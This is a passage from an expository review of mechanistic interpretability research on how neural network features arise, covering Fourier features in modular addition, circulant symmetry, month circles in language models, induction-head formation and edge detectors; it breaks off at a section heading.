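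Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each of four types, all modulo 59, and recorded which pair (a, b) made each neuron most active. For a neuron with equal phases, this happens where a = b. All neurons peaked there in networks that added the vectors, as the design requires, while neurons in networks that placed the vectors side by side peaked all over the table. In both kinds of transformer, neurons peaked close to a = b. On a standard measure of the distance between distributions, the two kinds of transformer were 0.02 to 0.03 apart, while each was 0.17 to 0.21 from the side-by-side networks.

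They also reanalysed the clock network that Zhong and colleagues published. At one of its frequencies, two directions accounted for over 99 percent of the variation in the neurons' totals, so this network had a disc as well. In deeper networks, they identified the plotted shapes by counting holes. A disc has none, a circle has one loop and a torus has two. In later layers, circles replaced both discs and tori.

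Transformers with learned attention seem to use mostly the pizza algorithm's midpoint, with a small contribution from the clock algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues show that the attention layers in these networks do much less multiplication than the clock requires, but they go too far in concluding that transformers with fixed and learned attention implement the same algorithm. In their own appendix, gradient symmetricity clearly separates the two kinds of transformer, with a distance of 0.78. Some neurons in the networks with learned attention also receive a wave in a + b, which only attention could have produced. The theorem about discs and tori assumes that no such waves are present, so it can't rule out the clock.

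This can be consistent with Nanda and colleagues' finding that neurons compute products of sines and cosines. A disc describes the summed inputs to ReLU, and applying ReLU to a sum of waves creates products.

### Swapping the activation function

He et al. tested how much a trained circuit depends on its activation function. They took their ReLU network, trained on the complete table modulo 23, and replaced ReLU with other functions without further training.

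| Function used after training | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 100% | 0.00000001 |
| Absolute value of x | 100% | 0.000 |
| x² | 100% | 0.000 |
| x⁴ | 100% | 0.00003 |
| x⁸ | 100% | 0.051 |
| eˣ | 100% | 0.00065 |
| x | 4.1% | 4.25 |
| x³ | 3.6% | 3.89 |

Using x or x³ as the activation function destroys the circuit completely, leaving accuracy near the 4.3 percent expected from guessing. Both are odd functions, so changing the sign of x changes the sign of the result. Even functions, such as x² and |x|, give the same result for x and −x. ReLU is the sum of an odd part and an even part, x/2 + |x|/2.

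Only the even part of the nonlinear function f matters because the phases are spread evenly around the circle, so a neuron with input phase φ has a partner with input phase close to φ + 180 degrees. The partner's input weights have the opposite signs, so its total input is −x when the first neuron's is x. Each neuron's output phase is twice its input phase, so the partner's is 2φ + 360 degrees, which is the same as the first neuron's 2φ. Together, the two neurons contribute their common output weight times f(x) + f(−x), in which the odd part of f cancels and the even part doubles.

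The even part also has to double the angle, and x² does so because cos² t = (1 + cos 2t)/2. Higher even powers work too, but they shrink the scores of pairs far apart on the circle. Such a pair's score is multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)| with ReLU and by the eighth power of that cosine with x⁸, which probably explains the higher loss with x⁸.

The experiment supports applying results about squaring neurons to trained ReLU circuits. It can't show that training with a different activation function would lead to the same weights, because the weights had already formed.

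### Convergence among large models

Researchers can rarely analyze a large model in this much detail, so they give two models the same inputs and measure how similar their hidden activity is. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow, even when some process images and others text. If this is right, architecture would matter less as networks get larger.

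*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the size of the networks alone can raise their similarity scores. One common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities among all the inputs in one network with those in another. With 1,000 inputs, two unrelated sets of random activity score about 0.09 if each has 100 neurons, but about 0.5 if each has 1,000. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score.

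Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the inputs of one model so that they no longer matched those of the other, and repeating the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best layers. They counted only similarity above what shuffling produced. The trend towards convergence then largely disappeared from CKA and other global measures. It survived in measures of whether an input has the same nearest neighbours in both models, though the distances to those neighbours differed between models. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that this contrast is still hard to interpret, because the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale.

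Even a corrected measure can miss a shared algorithm. If two networks run the clock with no frequencies in common, the CKA between their sinusoids across the complete table is exactly zero. Their nearest neighbours can differ too. Modulo 7, the numbers closest to 5 are 4 and 6 at frequency 1, but 1 and 2 at frequency 2. Real networks overlap more than this, but *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports a CKA of only 0.57 between modular addition networks that differed in their random initialisation. The measures can also make different algorithms look the same. A clock and a pizza with the same circles have identical number vectors but combine them differently.

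### What an explanation can aim to predict

An explanation of where features come from can reasonably aim to derive them across a range of architectures. For modular addition, sinusoids appear with ReLU and squaring neurons, with and without attention, and at several depths, although the networks that Zhong and colleagues couldn't classify may be exceptions. Predicting the algorithm also requires knowing the architecture, because whether the two input numbers share weights determines which phases a neuron can have. We can't expect the explanation to predict exact weights, even up to symmetry, because the random initialization affects which frequencies appear. The lottery account can at best give each outcome a probability. Simon and colleagues would not count this as a failure, since they compare a theory that describes everything to a map as large as the world.

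## Symmetry in the data as the source of features, from modular tables to language

Sinusoids appear in so many different architectures that they may come from the data rather than the network. Every learner of modular addition learns from the same table, where adding s to a and subtracting s from b never changes the answer. This symmetry may produce sinusoids in any learner. If so, theories about margins or competing frequencies only describe how particular networks reach features that any learner would find.

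### Why shift symmetry leads to waves

Suppose we count how often each pair of season names appears close together in a text, and the count depends only on how far apart the two seasons are in the year.

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Spring | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Summer | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Autumn | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Each row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last number moved to the front. A matrix with this property is circulant.

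An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers that keeps its proportions when we multiply it by the matrix, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix scales it. Multiplying the season matrix by (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (3, 0, −3, 0), so this list is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 3. The matrix has four independent eigenvectors, all of which can be written as waves.

| Eigenvector | Eigenvalue | Wave |
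|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 9 | Constant |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 3 | Cosine, one cycle per year |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 3 | Sine, one cycle per year |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 | Cosine, two cycles per year |

If we plot each season using the one-cycle cosine and sine as its coordinates, winter is at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1). These points lie on a circle in seasonal order, even though we started with only counts.

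The same thing happens at any size. Multiplying a wave by a circulant matrix adds up shifted copies of the wave, and the sum has the same frequency as the original. When the matrix is also symmetric, like this one, every shift to the left comes with an equal shift to the right. Since cos(w(x + d)) + cos(w(x − d)) = 2cos(wd)·cos(wx), the wave changes only in height. So all symmetric circulant matrices of a given size share the same waves as eigenvectors, and the counts affect only the eigenvalues.

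However, when several waves have the same eigenvalue, any mixture of them is also an eigenvector. In the season matrix, this only allows the circle to rotate. It matters much more in modular addition, because one-hot inputs contain every frequency at equal strength. Their similarity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, is circulant, but every list of numbers is an eigenvector of it, including the single 1 among zeros that a lookup neuron uses. Shift symmetry makes waves a natural choice, but something else has to separate one frequency from another here.

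### Learning the table without neurons

If sinusoids come from the data, a learner that isn't a neural network should find them too. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues tested this in *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) using recursive feature machines, which have no neurons and don't use gradient descent.

Their starting point is a kernel machine, which makes predictions by comparing a new input with every training example and adding up the training answers, weighted by similarity and by coefficients fitted to the data. For two inputs x and x′, one of their similarity measures is

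(x · Mx′)²

where the dot multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. M is a matrix that determines which parts of the input count. At the start, M leaves its input unchanged. Two pairs of numbers then have a similarity of 4 if they are identical, 1 if they share one number in the same position, and 0 otherwise. This is enough to fit the training pairs exactly, but it gives the machine no reason to connect 3 + 5 with 4 + 4.

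An ordinary kernel machine keeps the same M forever. A recursive feature machine updates it using the average gradient outer product, a matrix that records which parts of the input affect the predictions. Its entry for input positions i and j is

G(i, j) = average over training examples of Σ (∂f_c/∂x_i)·(∂f_c/∂x_j), summed over all answers c

where ∂f_c/∂x_i is how fast the score of answer c changes when entry i of the input changes. The entry is large when two positions push the same scores in the same direction. For example, if a predictor with two inputs computes 3x₁ and ignores x₂, the matrix has a 9 in its top left corner and zeros everywhere else.

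One iteration has three steps:

1. Solve a set of linear equations for the coefficients that fit every training example exactly.
2. Calculate the average gradient outer product G of the resulting predictor.
3. Replace M with the square root of G, the matrix that gives G when multiplied by itself.

In the example, the new M has a 3 in its top left corner. The machine now treats inputs that differ only in x₂ as identical, so its next predictor will ignore x₂ from the start.

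Mallinar and colleagues ran this on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 61. The machine's training loss was zero at every iteration. For about eight iterations, its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed near zero and its loss on them hardly changed. Accuracy then rose sharply to 100 percent. So grokking requires neither gradient descent nor a slow fall in training loss.

M has 122 rows and columns, one for each possible value of each input number. After training on addition, the two blocks of M that connect values of a with values of b were striped, with nearly equal entries along each diagonal. Mallinar and colleagues call these blocks circulant, whichever way the diagonals run. The stripes formed gradually during the early iterations, while the loss on unseen pairs was not improving.

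For multiplication, the stripes appeared only after Mallinar and colleagues reordered the numbers. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 cycle through 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. Multiplying two of these numbers adds their exponents, as in 2 · 6 = 3² · 3³ = 3⁵ = 5, so multiplication is addition modulo 6 under different labels. Ordering the rows and columns by such exponents made the blocks circulant.

To check that the stripes matter, one experiment transformed the inputs with a circulant matrix made from random numbers. An ordinary kernel machine trained on these transformed inputs learned addition and multiplication, and did better than the recursive machines that had to find their own features. The same transformation helped neural networks with squaring neurons. Trained on 17.5 percent of the table, they reached full accuracy within several hundred passes through the data, while networks with ordinary inputs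 hadn't reached it after 3,000.

### What the stripes leave unexplained

Mallinar and colleagues also found stripes in neural networks when they multiplied the first weight matrix by its transpose. The result matched the square root of the network's average gradient outer product, with correlations between 0.92 and 0.96 across the four operations. But this product adds up contributions from all the neurons, so we can infer little from it about any single neuron. A network whose neurons had some arbitrary shape, with a copy shifted to each of the 61 positions, would also produce circulant blocks. To explain why each neuron settles on one frequency, we still need the margin theorem or the training dynamics.

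The symmetry of the table alone doesn't produce the stripes either. If we add s to every first number and t to every second number, every answer goes up by s + t, and the result is still the addition table. A recursive feature machine starts with no preference among symbols, and G adds up the effects on all the answers, so on the complete table every entry of G in a block between a and b would have the same value, and there would be no stripes. Mallinar and colleagues trained on part of the table, so the missing pairs must have led the machine towards one pattern of stripes, much as random starting weights lead a neuron towards one frequency.

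Some learners fail even when the data is symmetric. The first iteration of a recursive feature machine is an ordinary kernel machine, which gets almost every unseen pair wrong despite having the same data as later iterations. Mallinar and colleagues prove that a kernel machine with suitable circulant features and the complete table carries out the clock algorithm, but they do not prove that the iterations always find such features. Their results make it unlikely that learning sinusoids requires neurons or gradient descent, but leave open which kinds of feature learning are enough.

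### When invariance forces waves

*Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) gives conditions under which symmetry determines the weights. Its theorem covers invariant networks, whose output stays the same when a symmetry operation, such as a shift, changes the input.

The simplest case is one neuron that reads a list of d numbers and has complex weights. A complex number combines two ordinary numbers, so each weight can hold both a cosine and a sine. Suppose the neuron's output never changes when the input shifts by one place, with the last number moving to the front. Shifting the input has the same effect as shifting the weights the other way, so the shifted weights compute the same function as the originals.

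The theorem also requires that weights of the same norm compute the same function only if they differ by a rotation. For a single neuron, such a rotation multiplies every weight by the same complex number z of size 1, so each weight must be z times its neighbour. After d steps we are back at the first weight, so z^d = 1. The only solutions are cos(2πk/d) + i·sin(2πk/d) for whole numbers k, so the weights form a wave at frequency k. For groups in which order matters, the same reasoning leads to irreducible representations.

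This proof does not involve a loss function, optimizer or training data, but its requirement about rotations is very strong, as the memorizing network that Morwani and colleagues constructed shows. For any two input lists x and y, the network's score for answer c is the sum of x(a)·y(b) over all pairs with a + b = c. Shifting x forward and y back by the same number of places leaves every score unchanged, so the network is invariant, but its neurons contain no waves. The theorem does not apply to it because a network built from waves can compute the same scores with completely different weights.

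Most practical networks have real-valued weights, which the theorem doesn't cover. Marchetti and colleagues extend it to the first layer of some deeper networks under further conditions, and they say it is unclear whether attention can meet the requirements. They also trained a network to give the same output for an input and its transformed copy, with a penalty that kept its weights perpendicular. They could reconstruct the group's entire multiplication table from the weights, usually even with fairly noisy data. However, training rewarded invariance directly, so this doesn't show how an ordinary network would become invariant.

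### The circle of months

Language models provide a better test, because nobody chooses the symmetry of their data. When researchers plot a model's internal activity for the names of the months, they form a circle in calendar order. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) derives this circle from co-occurrence statistics, which measure how often pairs of words appear near each other.

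They begin with word embeddings, lists of numbers that a simple model learns to represent words. For words i and j, let P(i, j) be the probability that they appear together, and P(i) and P(j) their individual probabilities. The quantity

M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)·P(j)) / (½·(P(i, j) + P(i)·P(j)))

is zero if the words appear together as often as chance would predict, and about 0.67 if they do so twice as often. In 2025, Karkada, Simon, Bahri and DeWeese had shown that word2vec, a well-known method for learning embeddings, approximately finds the vectors whose products with one another best match M. If the vectors have d entries, the best match uses the d strongest eigenvectors of M, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue.

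We now assume that how often two months appear together in the text, relative to chance, depends only on the time between them. April and June would then appear together about as often, relative to chance, as September and November. This makes the month part of M a circulant matrix, like the one for seasons, so with enough dimensions the embeddings must consist of waves.

Counts from Wikipedia fit this assumption well. They also show how quickly the association fades as the gap grows, which is roughly e^(−distance/σ) on a scale where the whole year has length 2. The number σ sets how far the association reaches. Adding up the contributions from both directions round the year, and from further trips round it, Karkada and colleagues find that the wave with n cycles per year has amplitude

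a_n = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

For σ = 1, the first amplitude is √(2/10.87), or about 0.43. The table compares the first three amplitudes with those for an association that fades ten times faster.

| | One cycle | Two cycles | Three cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 1 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| σ = 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

With σ = 1, the circle with one cycle per year is almost twice as wide as the next one. The formula is exact only for a large number of evenly spaced words, but when calculated for twelve months, this circle still accounts for about 60 percent of the variation among them. A plot of the two strongest directions therefore shows a circle. A third direction adds a wave with two cycles per year, which bends the circle into a saddle shape.

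With σ = 0.1, the amplitudes are much closer together, and as σ shrinks further they become equal, as they are for one-hot inputs. Unlike modular addition, which favours no frequency, language favours slow waves because nearby months appear together more often than distant ones. In the group tasks that Marchetti and colleagues later analysed, unequal strengths in the input likewise determined which features a network learned first.

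Historical years don't wrap around, so their matrix isn't quite circulant. Karkada and colleagues solve this case separately and again get waves, but the ends of the period change their frequencies. For σ = 1, the strongest wave completes about 0.65 of a cycle between the first year and the last, and the next one completes slightly more than a full cycle. Together they form an open, bent curve, to which weaker waves add ripples.

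### How well the theory fits

Karkada and colleagues compared these shapes with embeddings they made from 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia, and with the internal activity of Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google. In both, the months formed a circle and the years formed a rippled curve close to the predicted one. They excluded "May" when choosing the directions for the Wikipedia plots, because its other meaning moves it off the circle. In Gemma, this problem disappeared when the prompt made clear that the word was a month. The curve of years in the Wikipedia embeddings has kinks at the two world wars, where a few years are mentioned unusually often, which breaks the symmetry.

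The theory predicts the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves well, but usually gets their absolute size wrong. It assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, whereas the real matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive. A larger gap is that the proofs cover only word embeddings, while a language model learns from whole passages. The main evidence that the same statistics shape the language model's circle is that it looks like the circle in the word embeddings.

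### Removing the evidence about months

Karkada and colleagues tested the theory by removing all the information about which months appear together and checking whether the circle survived. They set P(i, j) to P(i)·P(j) for every pair of months, as though months appeared together only by chance. They describe this as removing every sentence in which two months co-occur, although they edited the statistics rather than the text. They then recalculated the embeddings, with 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words.

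The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the products of their vectors came close to the original co-occurrence figures, which the model no longer had.

The theory can explain why the circle survives, because many other words also have a season. "Ski" appears more often with December than with August, and "beach" more often with August. If each such word is used most at a particular time of year, the whole block of seasonal words in M has the same kind of symmetry as the months. The block's main eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words, while the edit affects only 144 entries, so with enough seasonal words the edit hardly changes the strongest eigenvectors.

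The features depend on the learner's limited capacity as well as on the symmetry of the text. With only 1,000 dimensions, the embeddings have to represent patterns that many words share, such as the seasons. If they had as many dimensions as there are words, they could reproduce the edited entries exactly, and the circle would disappear.

Karkada and colleagues checked the explanation by building embeddings from only the twelve months and a few other words, again without information about pairs of months. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to put the months in order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, were not enough.

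These experiments all used word embeddings. To show that seasonal statistics create the circle in a language model, someone would have to remove the seasonal pattern from all the words in its training text and train the model again.

### How language models add numbers

Numbers have a different pattern. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2-XL, an older language model with about 1.5 billion weights, in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They trained it further on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260, until it got 99.7 percent of new sums right.

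This is ordinary addition, without wrapping round, yet they found strong waves in the model's scores, with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. A wave with period 2 separates even answers from odd ones, and waves with periods 5 and 10 help identify the last digit. Slower waves indicate the rough size of the answer. For 15 + 93, the fast waves raise the scores of numbers ending in 8, the slow waves raise the scores of numbers around 108, and only 108 gets a high score from both.

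Zhou and colleagues then removed either the slow waves or the fast ones (periods up to about 10) from the outputs of the attention layers, the ordinary neuron layers, or both. The table shows the resulting accuracy.

| | Attention layers | Neuron layers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow waves removed | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast waves removed | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The mistakes fit this division of labour. Without slow waves in the neuron layers, the model tended to be wrong by 10, 50 or 100, with the last digit still correct. Without fast waves in the attention layers, its errors were smaller than 6.

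These waves come from pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, rather than from the training on addition. They are already present in the vectors that represent the numbers. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same network on addition from a random start, it had no strong fast waves, reached 94.4 percent accuracy, and was often off by one.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether these vectors were enough by training GPT-2-small, which has 124 million weights, on addition. When all the weights started at random, the model reached only 54 percent accuracy. When they gave it the pretrained number vectors, kept those fixed, and started the other weights at random, it reached 100 percent in each of five runs. This is unusually direct evidence about the origin of the features, because the two versions had the same architecture and task but got their number vectors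 from different sources.

It doesn't explain what in text produces periods of 2, 5 and 10. They probably arise because people write numbers in base ten, so numbers that share a last digit, or are equally round, tend to appear in similar contexts. Karkada and colleagues' theory could in principle predict waves from such a pattern, but they apply it to months, years and places, where association simply fades with distance.

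### Having a circle and computing with it

Showing that the statistics of text create a circle doesn't show that a model computes with it. Zhou and colleagues give evidence that a model does so for numbers, because removing the waves ruined its answers. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for similar evidence in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, three larger models that had received no extra training on sums.

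They describe each number's representation as a helix, which combines a straight line with circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. To test whether GPT-J used it, they gave the model one sum, then replaced its internal activity for the first number with the helix for a different number. They measured how much this raised the score of the answer to the new sum. At the best layer the increase was 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they copied over the real activity in full. The increase was 6.13 when they used a standard summary of the activity with the same number of dimensions as the helix. The helix did worse than this summary for integer division, for multiplying by 1.5 and for solving a simple equation, so it leaves out something those tasks need.

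Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models add with the clock algorithm. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices for a and b to the last position in the prompt, later neuron layers build a helix for a + b, and the layers after that turn it into an answer. Their main evidence for the clock in all three models is that the helix for a + b appears and affects the answer. The pizza algorithm also produces waves in a + b, though, so this evidence shows that the models compute with Fourier features but not which algorithm combines them.

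In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. It adds using the same waves that it uses for ordinary numbers, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and none of the steps is addition modulo 12. The model also represents the months on a circle, but it doesn't find the answer by turning that circle halfway round, although that would work.

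In a language model, the circle of months can come from which words appear together, whether or not the model ever has to add months. Small networks trained on modular addition form circles only as they learn to add, so a circle in one of them is better evidence that the network adds with it, though some of these networks use the pizza algorithm instead of the clock. If we had seen only the circle of months in Llama, we would probably have guessed, wrongly, that the model used the clock algorithm. Symmetry in the text could explain why Llama has the circle, but not why training led it to use base-ten addition when a circle of the right size was already there.

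## Circuits with no group behind them: induction heads and edge detectors

Months form a cycle and numbers share last digits, and these repeating patterns in the data suggest what the features should look like. Many useful circuits have no such pattern behind them. Two of the best studied are induction heads, which language models use to copy from earlier text, and the edge detectors in the first layer of image classifiers. With these circuits, researchers can test whether they can explain a circuit's origin without a mathematical group to suggest its features.

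### How an induction head works

Suppose a story introduces a character called Marta Quill and later mentions "Marta" again. A language model can predict "Quill" by finding the earlier "Marta" and copying the word that followed it, even if the name never appeared in its training data.

This takes two layers of attention. At each position, an attention head computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current position's query with the keys of that position and the earlier ones, then copies over an average of their values, giving the most weight to the best matches.

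1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each word to the word before it and copies information about that word. The position of "Quill" now also holds the information that "Marta" came just before.
2. In the second layer, the induction head at the later "Marta" looks for a position where the previous word was "Marta". It finds "Quill" and copies it to the output.

Catherine Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that this circuit appears abruptly during training. At about the same time, the loss drops sharply and the model gets much better at in-context learning, picking up a pattern or task from the prompt without changing its weights. Barez and colleagues describe how removing induction heads from small attention-only models damaged this ability. It is less clear how much in-context learning depends on induction heads in large models, because later researchers found that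 other heads do much of the learning from worked examples.

### Three parts that are useless alone

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) reproduced the sudden change in a two-layer transformer. Each training sequence contained two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the two characters again. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the network had to get the answer from the context. Its accuracy stayed at 50 percent for a while because it was guessing between the two labels in the sequence. It then rose to 99.99 percent as induction heads formed.

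To find out why, Singh and colleagues kept only one second-layer head and divided the circuit into three parts: the previous-token head, the matching of queries to keys in the second layer, and the copying of the label to the output. They then retrained the network with some of these parts fixed in their finished form from the start.

| Fixed from the start | Left to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
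| Nothing | All three parts | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Previous-token head | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | Previous-token head and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
| Previous-token head and copying | Matching | Almost smoothly |
| Previous-token head and matching | Copying | Smoothly |

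Singh and colleagues explain this with a toy model whose output is the product of three learned quantities. In the simplest version, three weights start at 0.01 and their product has to reach 1. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the product of the other two, so the weights barely move at first. Under gradient flow, they reach 0.5 at about t = 98. If we fix one weight at 1, the other two reach 0.5 at t = 4.1. If we fix two, the last one reaches it at t = 0.7, with no plateau. When all three weights are learning, they initially grow by the same law, da/dt = a², as the competing frequencies in a squaring neuron.

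The division into parts also explains some effects of the data. Having more kinds of character slowed the learning of only the matching part, while having more labels slowed only the copying part. Either change delayed the complete circuit.

The full network had eight heads in its second layer, and several became induction heads. Any one of them could learn the task alone. The head that learned fastest alone also became the strongest when all eight trained together, much as one frequency comes to dominate a neuron. But the second strongest was among the slowest to learn alone, so learning speed doesn't explain the rest of the ranking.

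### What the data must contain

Training favours this circuit only if copying improves predictions on the training data. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) cites a 2022 finding by Stephanie Chan and colleagues that in-context learning benefits from burstiness, the tendency of similar items to appear close together. Gautam Reddy later varied burstiness continuously in a similar classification task and found that in-context learning also benefits when a few classes are much more common than the rest. He modelled the induction head with three adjustable numbers that set its attention scores.

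Aoyama and colleagues looked for the corresponding conditions in text. They generated training data with the word-pair statistics of real English and varied two quantities in the second half of each passage. Frequency is how often a token reappears, and reliability is how often the token that followed it before follows it again. When 10 percent of tokens were reappearances, induction heads formed if reliability was at least 30 percent. When reliability was 10 percent, they never formed, however frequent the reappearances were. Two datasets with the same number of repeated pairs could therefore give different results.

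They also found a formula for when the circuit appears in models trained on ordinary text. If each update uses B passages of C tokens, the number of updates needed is about

574,000 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Model size made no significant difference from 50 million to 7 billion weights. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, but this somewhat overstates the formula's accuracy, because both counts are the number of updates multiplied by B and C. The exponents also come from fitting the data, and no theory yet derives them.

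*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that the training examples with the most influence on induction heads were spread evenly over training. Influential examples from early, middle or late stages all worked when the researchers swapped them in while the heads were appearing. The paper found no sign that the heads appear suddenly because the network has just met some especially useful examples. These results fit the three-part explanation, in which steady progress stays invisible until the parts work together.

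### Following the weights from zero

Several theorists have tried to prove that gradient descent finds induction heads. Many use Markov chains, sequences in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. If these probabilities change from sequence to sequence, a network can't memorize them, but an induction head can estimate them from the context. For example, if A has been followed by B three times and by C once, the head can attend to all four continuations and give B about three times the probability of C.

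Ezra Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on Markov chains with two to eight symbols. According to Aoyama and colleagues, the networks first gave every symbol equal probability, then based their predictions on how often each symbol had appeared, and finally on which symbol tended to follow which. Eshaan Nichani and colleagues (2024) showed that a two-layer transformer can learn to continue Markov chains from context, but they trained it with a special procedure that had separate stages.

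*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) analyses ordinary gradient descent on a network that reads N pairs of an item and a label, then one of the items again, and has to output that item's label. The network has two attention layers, but each layer's output goes into separate coordinates, so it doesn't mix with what was there before. All the weights start at zero.

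The items are random vectors with no preferred direction. Rotating them all the same way leaves the task statistically unchanged, so the average gradient can't change either. The only matrices that stay the same under every rotation are multiples of the identity, which scale a vector without turning it. The same reasoning applies to the labels, and a similar argument applies to the vectors that mark positions. A network with vectors of length 64 has 114,688 weights, but because of this symmetry only 19 numbers can change.

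In experiments, just three of the 19 became large:

- γ, in the output weights, passes on whatever the second layer has retrieved.
- β, in the second layer, matches the final item with items that the first layer has retrieved.
- α, in the first layer, makes each label attend to the item before it.

They play the same roles as Reddy's three numbers. When Muşat and colleagues let only these three change, the loss fell almost as before, but slightly sooner.

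In this reduced model, γ provably grows first, then β, then α. Before training, the attention layers average the context. The average contains a little of the right label, so passing it on already lowers the loss, and γ becomes large after a time proportional to N. The second layer can then learn to match items, but its signal is very weak because the untrained first layer blurs the items together, so β takes a time proportional to N². Once β is large, the first layer has a strong gradient and α grows quickly, so the whole process takes about four times as long when N doubles.

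This finding and Aoyama and colleagues' formula, which gives about 35 percent fewer updates when the context doubles, seem to conflict but can both be right. A longer passage of text contains more repetition and more tokens to learn from, while a longer list of random pairs mainly adds wrong answers. Aoyama and colleagues' models with longer contexts also needed more tokens before the circuit appeared. Someone predicting the effect of context length would first need to know which kind of data the network learns from.

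### Competing with memory

If labels stay the same throughout training, a network can memorize them instead of copying them from the context. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) analyses a small transformer trained on data in which most tokens have a usual partner that the network can memorize, while a small fraction of the data requires copying. Memorizing requires one component, while the induction head requires three. The induction head forms later than it would if all the data required copying, and the delay grows as the fraction that requires copying shrinks.

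An induction head can also disappear after it has formed. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a network to label 12,800 kinds of handwritten character. Each kind had a permanent label, and the context always held two labeled examples, one of them of the right kind. To test whether the network was copying the label from the context or recalling it from memory, they swapped the two examples' labels. At first the network mostly gave the swapped label, but after much more training it gave the one it had memorized. This is the reverse of grokking, in which a network memorizes first and generalizes later. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) describes the same gradual change in another classification task.

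In its final method, the network recalled which label belonged to a character but could output that label only if it appeared somewhere in the context. The second-layer heads still found a label and copied it, but the first-layer heads now attended to their own position instead of the previous one. When Singh and colleagues put the final second layer into earlier versions of the network, the network's behaviour barely changed at any stage after the initial plateau.

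Because memory and copying share the second layer, the slow growth of memory helps copying to form. In this setup, copying couldn't emerge quickly without that help. Memory delays copying in one study and helps it in the other, and the difference seems to depend on which parts they share. Singh and colleagues also made copying last by using the same drawing of a character in the context and in the question. Memory probably replaced copying in the original task partly because different drawings of a character are harder to match.

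Explanations of the induction head meet most of the six requirements. When labels are fixed, the network can memorize them instead, and changing the data changes which method it uses. Muşat and colleagues state their assumptions clearly, derive the form of the weights, and follow the weights as they grow. But their proof covers only a simplified network that starts at exactly zero, and the results on real text are mostly fitted rather than derived. An account based only on the best final solution would miss circuits that appear during training and later disappear.

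### Edge detectors and sparse coding

The first layer of an image classifier usually contains neurons that respond to an edge at a particular angle in one small part of the image. Cells in the mammalian visual cortex respond in much the same way. Most image classifiers are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters across the whole image, so their design already limits each first-layer neuron to a small part of it. In a fully connected network, every first-layer neuron has a weight for every pixel, and training has to make most of those weights close to zero to produce an edge detector.

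The classic explanation is sparse coding, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed in 1996. They described small patches of photographs as sums of basic patterns, and trained the patterns to reproduce the patches accurately with only a few patterns active at a time. This was enough to produce localized patterns like those in the visual cortex. Accurate reproduction alone isn't enough, because principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, gives patterns that cover the whole image.

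Sparse coding has a clearly defined objective, which includes a penalty on activity, and it predicts the right kind of filter. But image classifiers develop localized filters without such a penalty, as Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025) point out in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*. Sparse coding therefore can't explain the classifiers' filters unless ordinary training imitates its objective. *Covariance properties under natural image transformations for the generalized Gaussian derivative model* (2023) instead derives filter shapes from the symmetries of the visual world. This explains why such filters would be useful but not how training finds them.

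### Making the images Gaussian

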